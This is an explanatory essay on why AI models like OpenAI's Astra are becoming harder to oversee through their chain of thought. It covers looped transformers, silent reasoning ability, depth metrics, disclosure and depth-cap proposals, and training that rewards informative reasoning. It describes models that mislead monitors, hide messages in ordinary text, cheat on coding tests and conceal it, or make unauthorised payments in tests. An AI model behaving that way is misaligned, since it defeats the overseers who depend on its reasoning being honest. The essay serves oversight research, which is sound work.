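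Tests that count outcomes avoid much of this difficulty. In simulated office work, where a model could make an unauthorised payment or leak data, Astra caused an unintended outcome in 3.4% of runs and Sol in 18.8%. With a policy that told the models when to ask for approval, the rates were 3.0% and 8.0%. Astra therefore probably behaves better, at least in situations like these. Overseers still need to monitor models in situations that nobody thought to test. OpenAI says it will not accept further losses of monitorability beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to such situations.

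### Looping, ability, training and data

Press coverage focused on looping, but OpenAI's leadership has given other reasons why monitoring has become harder. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published three days after the release, Pachocki (2026) explains that OpenAI avoids rewarding or punishing the chain of thought during training, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything in it. This separation has become harder to maintain because models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those interactions. Models have also become better at reasoning about their own reasoning, and improvements in pretraining have made them more capable without any written reasoning. Pachocki does not include architecture among these factors.

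OpenAI is more explicit about controllability, saying it is "quite confident" that architectural changes did not cause Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. But that statement does not cover the other main change, the increase in Astra's silent ability. Looping could still contribute to that increase, as one would expect from extra computation behind each token. OpenAI also found that the two increases were correlated, possibly because a model with spare internal capacity can solve the problem and arrange the text at the same time. If so, an architecture that added silent ability would also add some control, and the two effects would be hard to separate.

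In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026), Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, attributes the shorter reasoning to the model's general ability. According to Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), which published a Chinese translation, Raschka argues that a better model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it needs to write out less reasoning. Raschka points out that Luna, another model in the GPT-5.6 family, uses 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, yet nobody concluded that Sol was less interpretable.

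This is a good explanation of why the text got shorter, and OpenAI's comparisons at equal length support it. But shorter reasoning still gives a monitor less evidence, whatever the reason for it, as OpenAI's 2025 comparison of small and large models had already suggested. General ability also can't explain why Astra's longer reasoning remained misleading on some tests.

The third candidate is reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's March study found that more training after pretraining had reduced earlier models' control over their chain of thought. Astra's control, by contrast, increased during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not directly reward or punish the reasoning to any significant extent. Since the same kind of training had the opposite effect before, something else about Astra must also have changed,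 such as its starting ability, its tasks or the way rewards for other behaviour affect its reasoning.

The fourth candidate is training data, which includes more and more text written by language models. A new model may therefore learn from reasoning that is already brief or tidied up for a reader. There is experimental evidence that data alone can make a model less monitorable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* describes three small test models that had become less monitorable in different ways, one of them after further training on artificial documents. An extra stage of training, which rewarded reasoning that carries more information about the model's own output, improved monitorability in all three. If Astra's decline comes mainly from training or data, a similar stage might reverse some of it without any change to the architecture.

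### OpenAI's November study

In November, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI published a study of these causes. They measured how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data each affected no-CoT capability and CoT controllability, two proxies for monitorability.

A model with high no-CoT capability may leave a monitor no reasoning to read, while one with high controllability may write reasoning that misleads it. Both proxies are easier to measure than monitorability itself, because researchers need only problems with known answers or instructions that a program can check, and don't have to find a model that misbehaves.

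| Change | Effect in the November study |
|---|---|
| Lower perplexity after pretraining | Improves no-CoT capability |
| Some architectural changes | Improve no-CoT capability |
| Reinforcement learning | Can increase controllability |
| Model-generated data | Can increase controllability |

The pattern agrees with what OpenAI said about Astra in September. Architecture affects what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, and training affects how well it can control what it writes. Critics at the time therefore had reason to think that an architecture can reduce the need for written reasoning, and OpenAI had reason to deny that looping caused the jump from 16.1% to 60.9%. The finding covers only some architectural changes, so a developer can't know whether a new design is harmful without testing it.

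The proxies, which Pachocki and colleagues call imperfect, could mislead. A model with high no-CoT capability might still be easy to monitor if training gave it the habit of writing out its reasoning every time, even for problems it could solve silently. Another model might have little silent ability and poor control, but write in a shorthand that no monitor can follow. The proxies also don't measure how much a given increase in them reduces monitorability. A tenfold longer time horizon might make no difference to a monitor if the tasks that matter take people a week.

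Despite these limits, the researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale them up, even without looping or any other change in architecture. Pretraining directly optimizes for lower perplexity, which on their account makes this monitoring less effective.

### Perplexity and silent ability

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. For a text of N tokens, it is

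perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × sum of ln p(token))

where p(token) is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8. If it gave 1/4, its perplexity would be 4, as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens each time instead of eight.

Improving this number plausibly requires a model to do more work without writing it out, because ordinary text often states results without the steps behind them. A web page may give the product of two numbers right after the numbers themselves, and a mystery novel may name the culprit after 300 pages of clues. To give the right token a high probability, the model has to work out the answer before writing it, and training rewards it for doing so within a single pass.

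In a December 5 post, draganover used perplexity figures released by OpenAI and Anthropic to collect evidence that the relation holds across models from several developers. The post reports a strong correlation between the perplexity of a base model (one that has had only pretraining) and the no-CoT capability of the finished model, and argues that architectural changes can increase that capability further.

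The post's numbers given here come from Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), a satirical summary written by an AI system, so they deserve caution. An internal OpenAI model has an estimated no-chain-of-thought time horizon of 25 minutes (range 15 to 50). If the trend continued, models could do hour-long tasks without writing out their reasoning by 2027. A check on open models covered 25 models.

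Testing commercial models from outside is difficult because customers can't always turn reasoning off. According to Barlark, the analysis excluded Claude models that reasoned in more than 10% of samples and counted any remaining sample with reasoning as wrong. Counting those samples as wrong makes the estimates conservative, since a model might have answered some of them correctly without reasoning.

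The same summary has the only figures here that bear directly on looping. If better prediction fully explained Astra's silent ability, that ability should be about what its perplexity implies. On one benchmark, Astra's silent ability was about 6.6 standard deviations above a trend fitted to earlier models. Its November successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was about 8 standard deviations above the trend on another benchmark. OpenAI's analysis placed Astra on the trend, but it included Astra when fitting the line.

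Including a model in the trend line used to judge it can make its score look much less unusual. Suppose four earlier models, each one step better at prediction than the last, score 10, 20, 30 and 40 without reasoning. Their trend implies 50 for the fifth model, but it scores 80, which is 30 points too high. A line fitted to all five points gives an expected score of 68, which reduces the gap to 12. With few models in the comparison, an unusual one shifts the line towards its own score.

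The figures are consistent with an extra effect of architecture, but they don't isolate one. The standard deviation measures how far the earlier models scattered around their trend, so if they scattered very little, a gap of 6.6 standard deviations could be small in practical terms. Both Astra models also lie at or beyond the edge of the range used to fit the line, where a straight trend may not hold. Astra also differs from its predecessors in reinforcement learning and data, which could put it above the line regardless of any looping. GPT-6.2 Astra is weaker evidence than an independent second case would be, because it belongs to the same family and probably shares much of its design. The two figures come from different benchmarks, so they don't show that GPT-6.2 Astra is further from the trend than Astra.

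UK AISI has also found a broader decline in monitorability. In May 2026, before Astra's release, it published a report on how the foundations of AI oversight were likely to erode. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening in the institute's tests of leading models, some faster than it had expected. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026), a post about the results, notes that AI agents have not always behaved as intended in recent incidents, including one during the institute's own testing. If the same weakening occurs in models without loops, looping cannot be the main cause of the decline.

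### The argument about a race

The strongest reaction to Astra concerned what other companies would do next. Tech Brew reported that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, warned that the shift could be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Even if OpenAI uses looping cautiously, Astra's success shows other companies that the method works. Shopifreaks reports that researchers inside and outside OpenAI feared rivals would adopt recurrent depth without keeping to OpenAI's limit.

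Pachocki also warned against a race toward unmonitorable models, but for a different reason: he thought confused reporting could set one off (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*). If competitors believed that OpenAI had gained its lead by hiding most of the model's reasoning, they might copy something OpenAI had not done. Greenblatt and Pachocki had both signed Korbak and colleagues' 2025 paper, which asked developers to measure and report monitorability, so they agreed that monitorability mattered and disagreed mainly about what Astra had changed.

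A simple game-theory model shows when such a race would happen. Suppose two developers can each deepen their AI model's hidden reasoning. If only one does, it wins customers worth 3 from its rival. Each developer that goes deeper also makes AI harder to oversee, which lowers both developers' payoffs by 2.

| | Rival holds back | Rival goes deeper |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 0 | −5 |
| Developer goes deeper | 1 | −4 |

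The numbers are the developer's payoffs. Each developer does better by going deeper whatever the other does, so both end up at −4 when they could have had 0. But if the customers are worth only 1, going deeper alone gives 1 − 2 = −1, and each developer does better by holding back whatever the other does. The race therefore depends on whether the commercial gain exceeds the part of the harm that falls on the developer itself.

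The evidence on the first of these quantities is mixed. Extra loops brought little benefit in Ouro and quickly diminishing gains in the models that He and colleagues studied. If the same is true of leading models, few companies would gain much from going far beyond a factor of two. But design changes like those that He and colleagues proposed could make further loops worthwhile, and competitors will look for others. A company also bears only part of any harm its model causes, so its own calculation will tend to favour going deeper.

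Looped transformers have been in the published literature since 2018, and Raschka pointed out that nobody had shown looping to be responsible for Astra's results, a point the November study partly supports. Skeptics could cite both facts to argue that the alarm was overdone. But a race would still be a concern even if looping didn't make Astra harder to monitor, as long as hidden computation can raise scores or lower costs and buyers don't pay for monitorability.

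In the same essay, Pachocki argued that voluntary restraint by one company would not be enough. Pachocki judged that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and hoped that developers would slow down voluntarily until they shared safety standards, which outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. In the model above, a shared limit works by preventing either company from gaining customers while its rival holds back, but only if each can check that the other complies.

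Limiting depth alone would not address the largest known influence on silent ability, which is improvement in perplexity. According to Barlark, draganover concludes that stopping the growth of silent ability would probably require stopping improvements in perplexity, and that even this would not be enough, because architecture and training can add silent ability on their own. Few developers would agree to stop improving perplexity, because most of what their models can do depends on better prediction. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan instead points to monitors that read a model's activations directly, and Pachocki hopes to combine such monitors with chain-of-thought monitoring.

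## Proposals to disclose or limit hidden reasoning before training

By the time a developer can test a finished model for monitorability, it has already chosen the architecture and paid for the training. Several proposals therefore call for developers to consider oversight while designing a model. In a July 2025 position paper, Korbak and colleagues, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, recommended that developers weigh monitorability when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. Under their proposal, a company that chose an architecture whose reasoning nobody could monitor would explain the decision in the model's system card.

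The paper set no limit and left each company to weigh the tradeoffs. Korbak and colleagues thought some loss of monitorability might be worth accepting, for instance if supervising the reasoning directly made a model much better aligned, and they warned that firm commitments could hinder better safety methods. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) advises developers to prefer, "all else equal", architectures that need written text for long reasoning, until interpretability methods provide similar insight. But developers would hardly consider hidden reasoning unless it promised lower costs or better results, so all else is rarely equal. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, treats this as a coordination problem, like the race that some researchers feared after Astra's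 release.

### Deciding where hidden computation ends

A rule that applies before training needs a test that works on a plan. Opaque serial depth comes close, but it depends on which states someone counts as readable. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a rule for this. In their version, NLS depth, the count restarts only at "natural-language-rooted" nodes, which are points in the computation that meet three conditions:

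1. Pretraining taught the model to produce human-understandable material there, such as text, code or images.
2. The model can output only tokens that got their meaning from that pretraining, apart from a few markers with a fixed meaning, such as "end of text".
3. The developer has not changed the model so that it treats the tokens as a different kind of data.

Training therefore must not backpropagate through these points. Backpropagation traces an error backwards through a network to calculate how to adjust each weight. If it passed through the tokens, training could tune them as signals for later layers, regardless of what they meant to a reader.

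The third condition closes a loophole. Researchers can train a pair of models to translate activations into text and back. A developer could use such a pair to pass one step's activations to the next as paragraphs of English, and claim that the model reasons in words. Sheffield and colleagues would still count the whole chain as hidden, because the pair is rewarded for producing text from which the activations can be reconstructed, and the text's apparent meaning may have nothing to do with the information it carries.

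A developer can check the conditions before training, because they depend only on the architecture, the training plan and the intended use. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't affect the result, even if it makes the text unreadable.

### From an ordinary transformer to a full-bandwidth one

Like Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Sheffield and colleagues count the steps in a circuit, but each of their gates can apply any function to two 32-bit values. They allow at most 10²⁶ gates, since an unlimited number could compute anything in very few steps. For a standard transformer the result is roughly

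NLS depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d the width of the residual stream and S the length of the text in tokens, with both logarithms rounded up. An invented model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 60 × (4 × 13 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. The table shows what happens to this model if its developer changes how information moves from one step to the next.

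| Version of the model | What passes between steps | When the count restarts | Approximate NLS depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | tokens | at every token | 5,160 |
| Looped, all layers run four times | activations between loops, then a token | at every token | 20,640 |
| Coconut, 1,000 latent steps | activation vectors | when it writes the answer | 5.2 million |
| Full-bandwidth transformer, 10,000 tokens | tokens and activation vectors | never within the text | 52 million |

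Coconut fails the second condition because an activation vector can take values that no token has. A full-bandwidth transformer writes ordinary text but also passes activations from each token to the next. Its tokens may meet all three conditions, but the longest path bypasses them, so a monitor could read fluent reasoning while most of the computation happens in the activations.

Sheffield and colleagues also work through a real model, Gemma3-1B, which has 26 layers. In 22 of them, attention covers only 512 tokens, and the bound is 73 operations, 45 for attention and 28 for the MLP. In the other four it covers all 32,768 tokens. Adding up 64 times as many values takes six more steps, which makes 79. Choosing the output token takes another 32:

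22 × 73 + 4 × 79 + 32 = 1,954

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a bound of 4,490 for the same model and text length. Much of the difference comes from how the two groups count. For example, Sheffield and colleagues let a single gate do what takes several operations in the older count, and they pack two 16-bit activations into one value. A depth figure therefore means little unless the counting method is given. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that companies with secret architectures report depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, counted the same way.

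Among open-weight models, depth has grown slowly, roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters active per token. If active parameters grow with the square root of training compute, following an established scaling rule, depth grows with the eighth root of compute. Training compute for leading models has increased about fivefold a year, so depth would grow by about 22% a year (5^(1/8) ≈ 1.22) and double every three to four years. Running every layer twice would double depth immediately. No open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000.

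### What companies would report and who would check it

A companion proposal, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), would have companies publish the approximate depth of their near-frontier models, defined as general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public models from six months earlier. This includes prototypes used only internally, because a design is easier to abandon before it reaches a product. Companies would also disclose whether their AI agents exchange activations or store them as shared memories.

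An outside evaluator would verify the figures but wouldn't have to see the architecture. It could interview employees and give them a way to report false statements. About every six months, outside experts would review the company's evidence on monitorability and run their own tests. Each company would also publish a policy stating which architectures it considers risky, what evidence would change that judgment, and how it weighs performance against monitorability.

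Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, propose a broader set of disclosures, which they chose from 21 candidates:

- access for qualified outsiders to the raw chain of thought and the relevant architecture specifications
- a score from 0 to 4 for how easily a person can follow the reasoning
- results from several tests of whether the text reflects the model's actual reasoning
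- the share of harmful behaviour that escapes the monitor
- how much better a monitor does with the reasoning than with actions alone

The first item matters most here, because outsiders need the text to reproduce the other four, and need to know the architecture to tell whether the model needs the text. Davies and Bearman would give government bodies, accredited researchers, independent verification organisations and evaluators working inside the companies access. They examined what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed up to October 2026. No company had reported on all five items, but at least one had reported on each item.

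The companies have promised little about architecture. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic would "generally seek" to share architectural information with external evaluators if it is highly relevant to a risk assessment, but notes a high risk of accidental leaks. Google DeepMind may provide raw reasoning to help evaluators put a limit on hidden abilities, if this is proportionate to a specific purpose. In both cases, the company decides when its conditions apply. OpenAI's public comparison of Astra's depth with GPT-4's is closer to what Redwood wants, but OpenAI gave no method and the comparison had no outside check.

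### What the EU code requires

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice gives them one way to comply. Constantin is only partly right that the code turns the 2025 paper's request into a filing to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires companies that sign it to send the AI Office a report on each model they put on the EU market. In the report, the company must describe the model's architecture at a high level and how it differs from that of its other models. It must also explain any material change in the landscape of severe risks, such as a new architecture that greatly improves capability or efficiency, or a chain of thought that has become harder for people to read. The company must keep a detailed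 description of the architecture and provide it on request. It must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's chains of thought, if available, unless the model is as safe as one already assessed.

A company that switched to latent reasoning would therefore find it hard to comply without telling the AI Office. But the code doesn't require the company to calculate depth or run a monitorability test, and it doesn't limit hidden reasoning. The report is normally due by the time the model goes on the market, long after the architecture is settled. A partial exception is that the company must outline the techniques it plans to use on the model over the next six months. The public may learn much less than the AI Office, because published summaries can leave out sensitive commercial information.

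Enforcement depends on the AI Office having people who can judge such a report. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting called for the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff and for a team to follow technical developments. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission's enforcement powers begin on August 2, 2026 and include requests for information, access to models and recalls.

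### Limiting depth or testing the result

Disclosure alone may not change what companies build. OpenAI reported Astra's weaker monitorability and released it anyway, which Davies and Bearman take as a sign that damage to a company's reputation may not be enough to deter it. A stricter rule would cap depth. It would have to set a maximum, a counting method and a reference model, and it would have to cover the deepest configuration in use, including any memories and messages that people can't read. Someone would also have to check the plan before a large training run began. Evaluators who work inside the company are better placed to do this, because a review every six months could easily miss the start of a run.

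A depth ceiling could easily allow today's open text-reasoning models while ruling out Coconut with 1,000 steps. A ceiling of 100,000 would be almost six times the depth of the deepest open model, and Coconut would still exceed it many times over. Looped transformers are much closer in depth to today's models. Any ceiling meant to restrict loops would be partly arbitrary, because four loops might put a model just above the deepest open models and two loops well below them, and the controlled tests on Ouro don't show where monitoring starts to fail.

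The discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* ("neuralese" means reasoning in vectors instead of words) proposes a different rule, under which companies would use a model internally only if it fails to complete difficult sabotage tasks without a monitor catching it, even after training that brings out its ability to do so. The monitor could use any interpretability method the company uses in practice. A latent-reasoning model would pass if researchers had good tools for reading its activations, and an ordinary transformer with uninformative text would fail.

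One objection is that this test comes too late. By then, staff would have spent months on a model they badly want to release, and would argue over whether the test was fair. Retraining with another architecture would be extremely expensive, so the company would probably settle for a partial fix. The test also covers only kinds of sabotage that somebody has thought of, whereas people who read chains of thought sometimes notice things they weren't looking for.

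The proposer answers that it is easier to get a design dropped once there is clear evidence against it. But that evidence may be slow to appear. Suppose an old and a new architecture can both do 10-minute tasks silently at first, and this time doubles with each generation for the old one and triples for the new one. After one generation the figures are 20 and 30 minutes, a difference that could be noise. After three they are 80 and 270 minutes, and by then the company may have built everything around the new design. This is a good argument for some rule about architecture, though finished models would still need testing. In the same reply, the proposer suggests committing to both.

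### Shallow models with uninformative text

A low NLS depth limits how long a model can reason without writing anything down, but it doesn't guarantee that the text it writes is informative. Developers can train a model to do several steps of a calculation in one pass instead of writing them out. This shortens the text without changing the depth, because the model uses layers it already had. Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to hide its reasons, although *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* notes that in some earlier experiments the text stayed legible under such pressure. OpenAI's explanation of Astra's greater control over its reasoning points to causes of this kind, which a depth limit wouldn't address.

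Sheffield and colleagues left legibility out because nobody can judge it before training. They also worry that a legibility requirement would encourage companies to train models to write clean-looking text, which could make the text less honest. They expect unreadable text to be easier to fix in models of low depth, and they want companies to report depth alongside direct tests of monitorability. These replies are reasonable, but they make depth a poor choice as the only measure in a rule.

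A shallow model trained on a deep model's output might learn to hide messages in ordinary text, a skill it might never have developed alone. Measuring the shallow model's depth would not reveal this, so Sheffield and colleagues ask companies to disclose when they train on the output of high-depth models. For groups of agents that exchange activations, they also propose measuring the total computation in the largest system whose parts communicate without readable text.

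### Designs that score badly without hiding much

Depth can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, runs two normalisation procedures in each of its 61 layers, and each procedure adds about 100 steps, or 12,200 in total. Each procedure adjusts only 16 numbers and has no learned weights, so it can't do any hidden planning. Sheffield and colleagues call the result a flaw in their definition. Without these procedures, the longest remaining path is only 25% shorter, presumably because other long computations run alongside them.

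DiffusionGemma is a harder case because Engels and colleagues found the vectors it passes between steps mostly readable. NLS depth still counts them as hidden, because they are weighted mixtures of tokens, which were not used in the model's pretraining. A developer who restricts a new design so that people can read its internal states would therefore get no credit for it. Sheffield and colleagues reply that such interpretability work probably can't replace written reasoning and will become less effective as models grow. A fixed ceiling would make this prediction harder to test in large models.

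They also reply that a company could explain a harmless exception by disclosing a few facts, such as how much computation and how many learned weights it involves. They add that the known overestimates are small compared with the thousandfold increases that latent reasoning could bring. This comparison is convincing for a ceiling far above existing models, but much less so for one at twice the depth of GPT-4, where a 25% error could decide whether a model complies.

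### Commercial secrecy

Architectures are valuable secrets, and raw reasoning is sensitive too, because rivals can train models on it. Reporting only a ratio reveals little. If a company says its model is 1.8 times as deep as a public one, competitors can't tell whether it added layers, loops or a new kind of attention. The drawback is that nobody else outside the company can tell either, and these changes may affect monitoring differently.

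Interviews keep more of a company's information confidential than document access does, but they provide weaker evidence. An evaluator who never sees the design has to trust that the people interviewed understand it and that anyone who knows better will speak up. Giving a regulator the full description under a duty of confidentiality, as the EU code allows, would let it check the calculation. *Total research transparency would be nice*, written soon after its author led a review of risks at several AI companies, criticizes the requirement that outside evaluators justify in advance every piece of information they want to publish. Redwood Research accepts that its proposal would reveal some intellectual property, but argues that the public interest outweighs this.

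### Rewarding informative reasoning after the design is fixed

Once a developer has settled on an architecture, training can still affect how much of the reasoning is worth reading. In the extra training stage that *Monitorability Is Trainable* proposes, which rewards informative reasoning, the model writes several chains of thought and outputs for each prompt. The method then calculates how probable each output would be after each chain of thought:

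reward = (1 ÷ length of output) × [ln p(output | its own reasoning) − ln (average p(output | each sampled reasoning))]

Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 after three other reasoning texts. The average of all four is 0.3, so the reward is ln(0.8 ÷ 0.3) ≈ 0.98. If the probability were 0.8 after all four texts, the reward would be zero, because the answer's own reasoning would not help predict it.

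The calculation needs no monitor and no examples of misbehaviour, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to fool. The reward stops rising for chains of thought that are already among the most informative, so training focuses on the least informative ones. A penalty also discourages the model from changing which outputs follow a given text, because the model could otherwise raise its reward by inventing a private code.

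In one experiment, the researchers first trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B to reason more briefly, which lowered its score for coverage and legibility on science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new training recovered 56% of that drop while keeping 80% of the reduction in tokens. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the drop.

Another model had learned to cheat on coding tests and hide it. A monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating before the new training and 37.4% afterwards, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. The cheating itself fell from 86% of attempts to 27%. Longer text doesn't explain the improvement, because when the researchers rewarded only length, the model wrote about as much but the monitor caught just 3.9% of its cheating. Without the penalty on changed meanings, the monitor caught more, but its false alarms rose to 20%.

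Other methods from October 2026 use different training signals. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) uses a monitor during training, with a reward of 4 points when the monitor correctly detects the target behaviour and a penalty of 2 when it is wrong. This targets monitorability more directly, but the model may learn to suit that one monitor. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) addresses rewards that accidentally favour bad behaviour. A language model examines sampled outputs with their scores and describes what the reward seems to favour, which encourages the model being trained to discuss the reward openly in its reasoning.

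A reward for informative text can't replace a rule about architecture. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* shows that monitoring requires a link between text and output, but that this link isn't sufficient because a monitor may be unable to extract the information. The text can also predict an output without recording how the model arrived at it. A deep latent-reasoning model could work out a plan silently, state its next action clearly and earn a high reward. *Monitorability Is Trainable* tested only models that reason in text, and it says further work must establish whether the gains survive continued training, deliberate evasion and a growing ability to reason silently.
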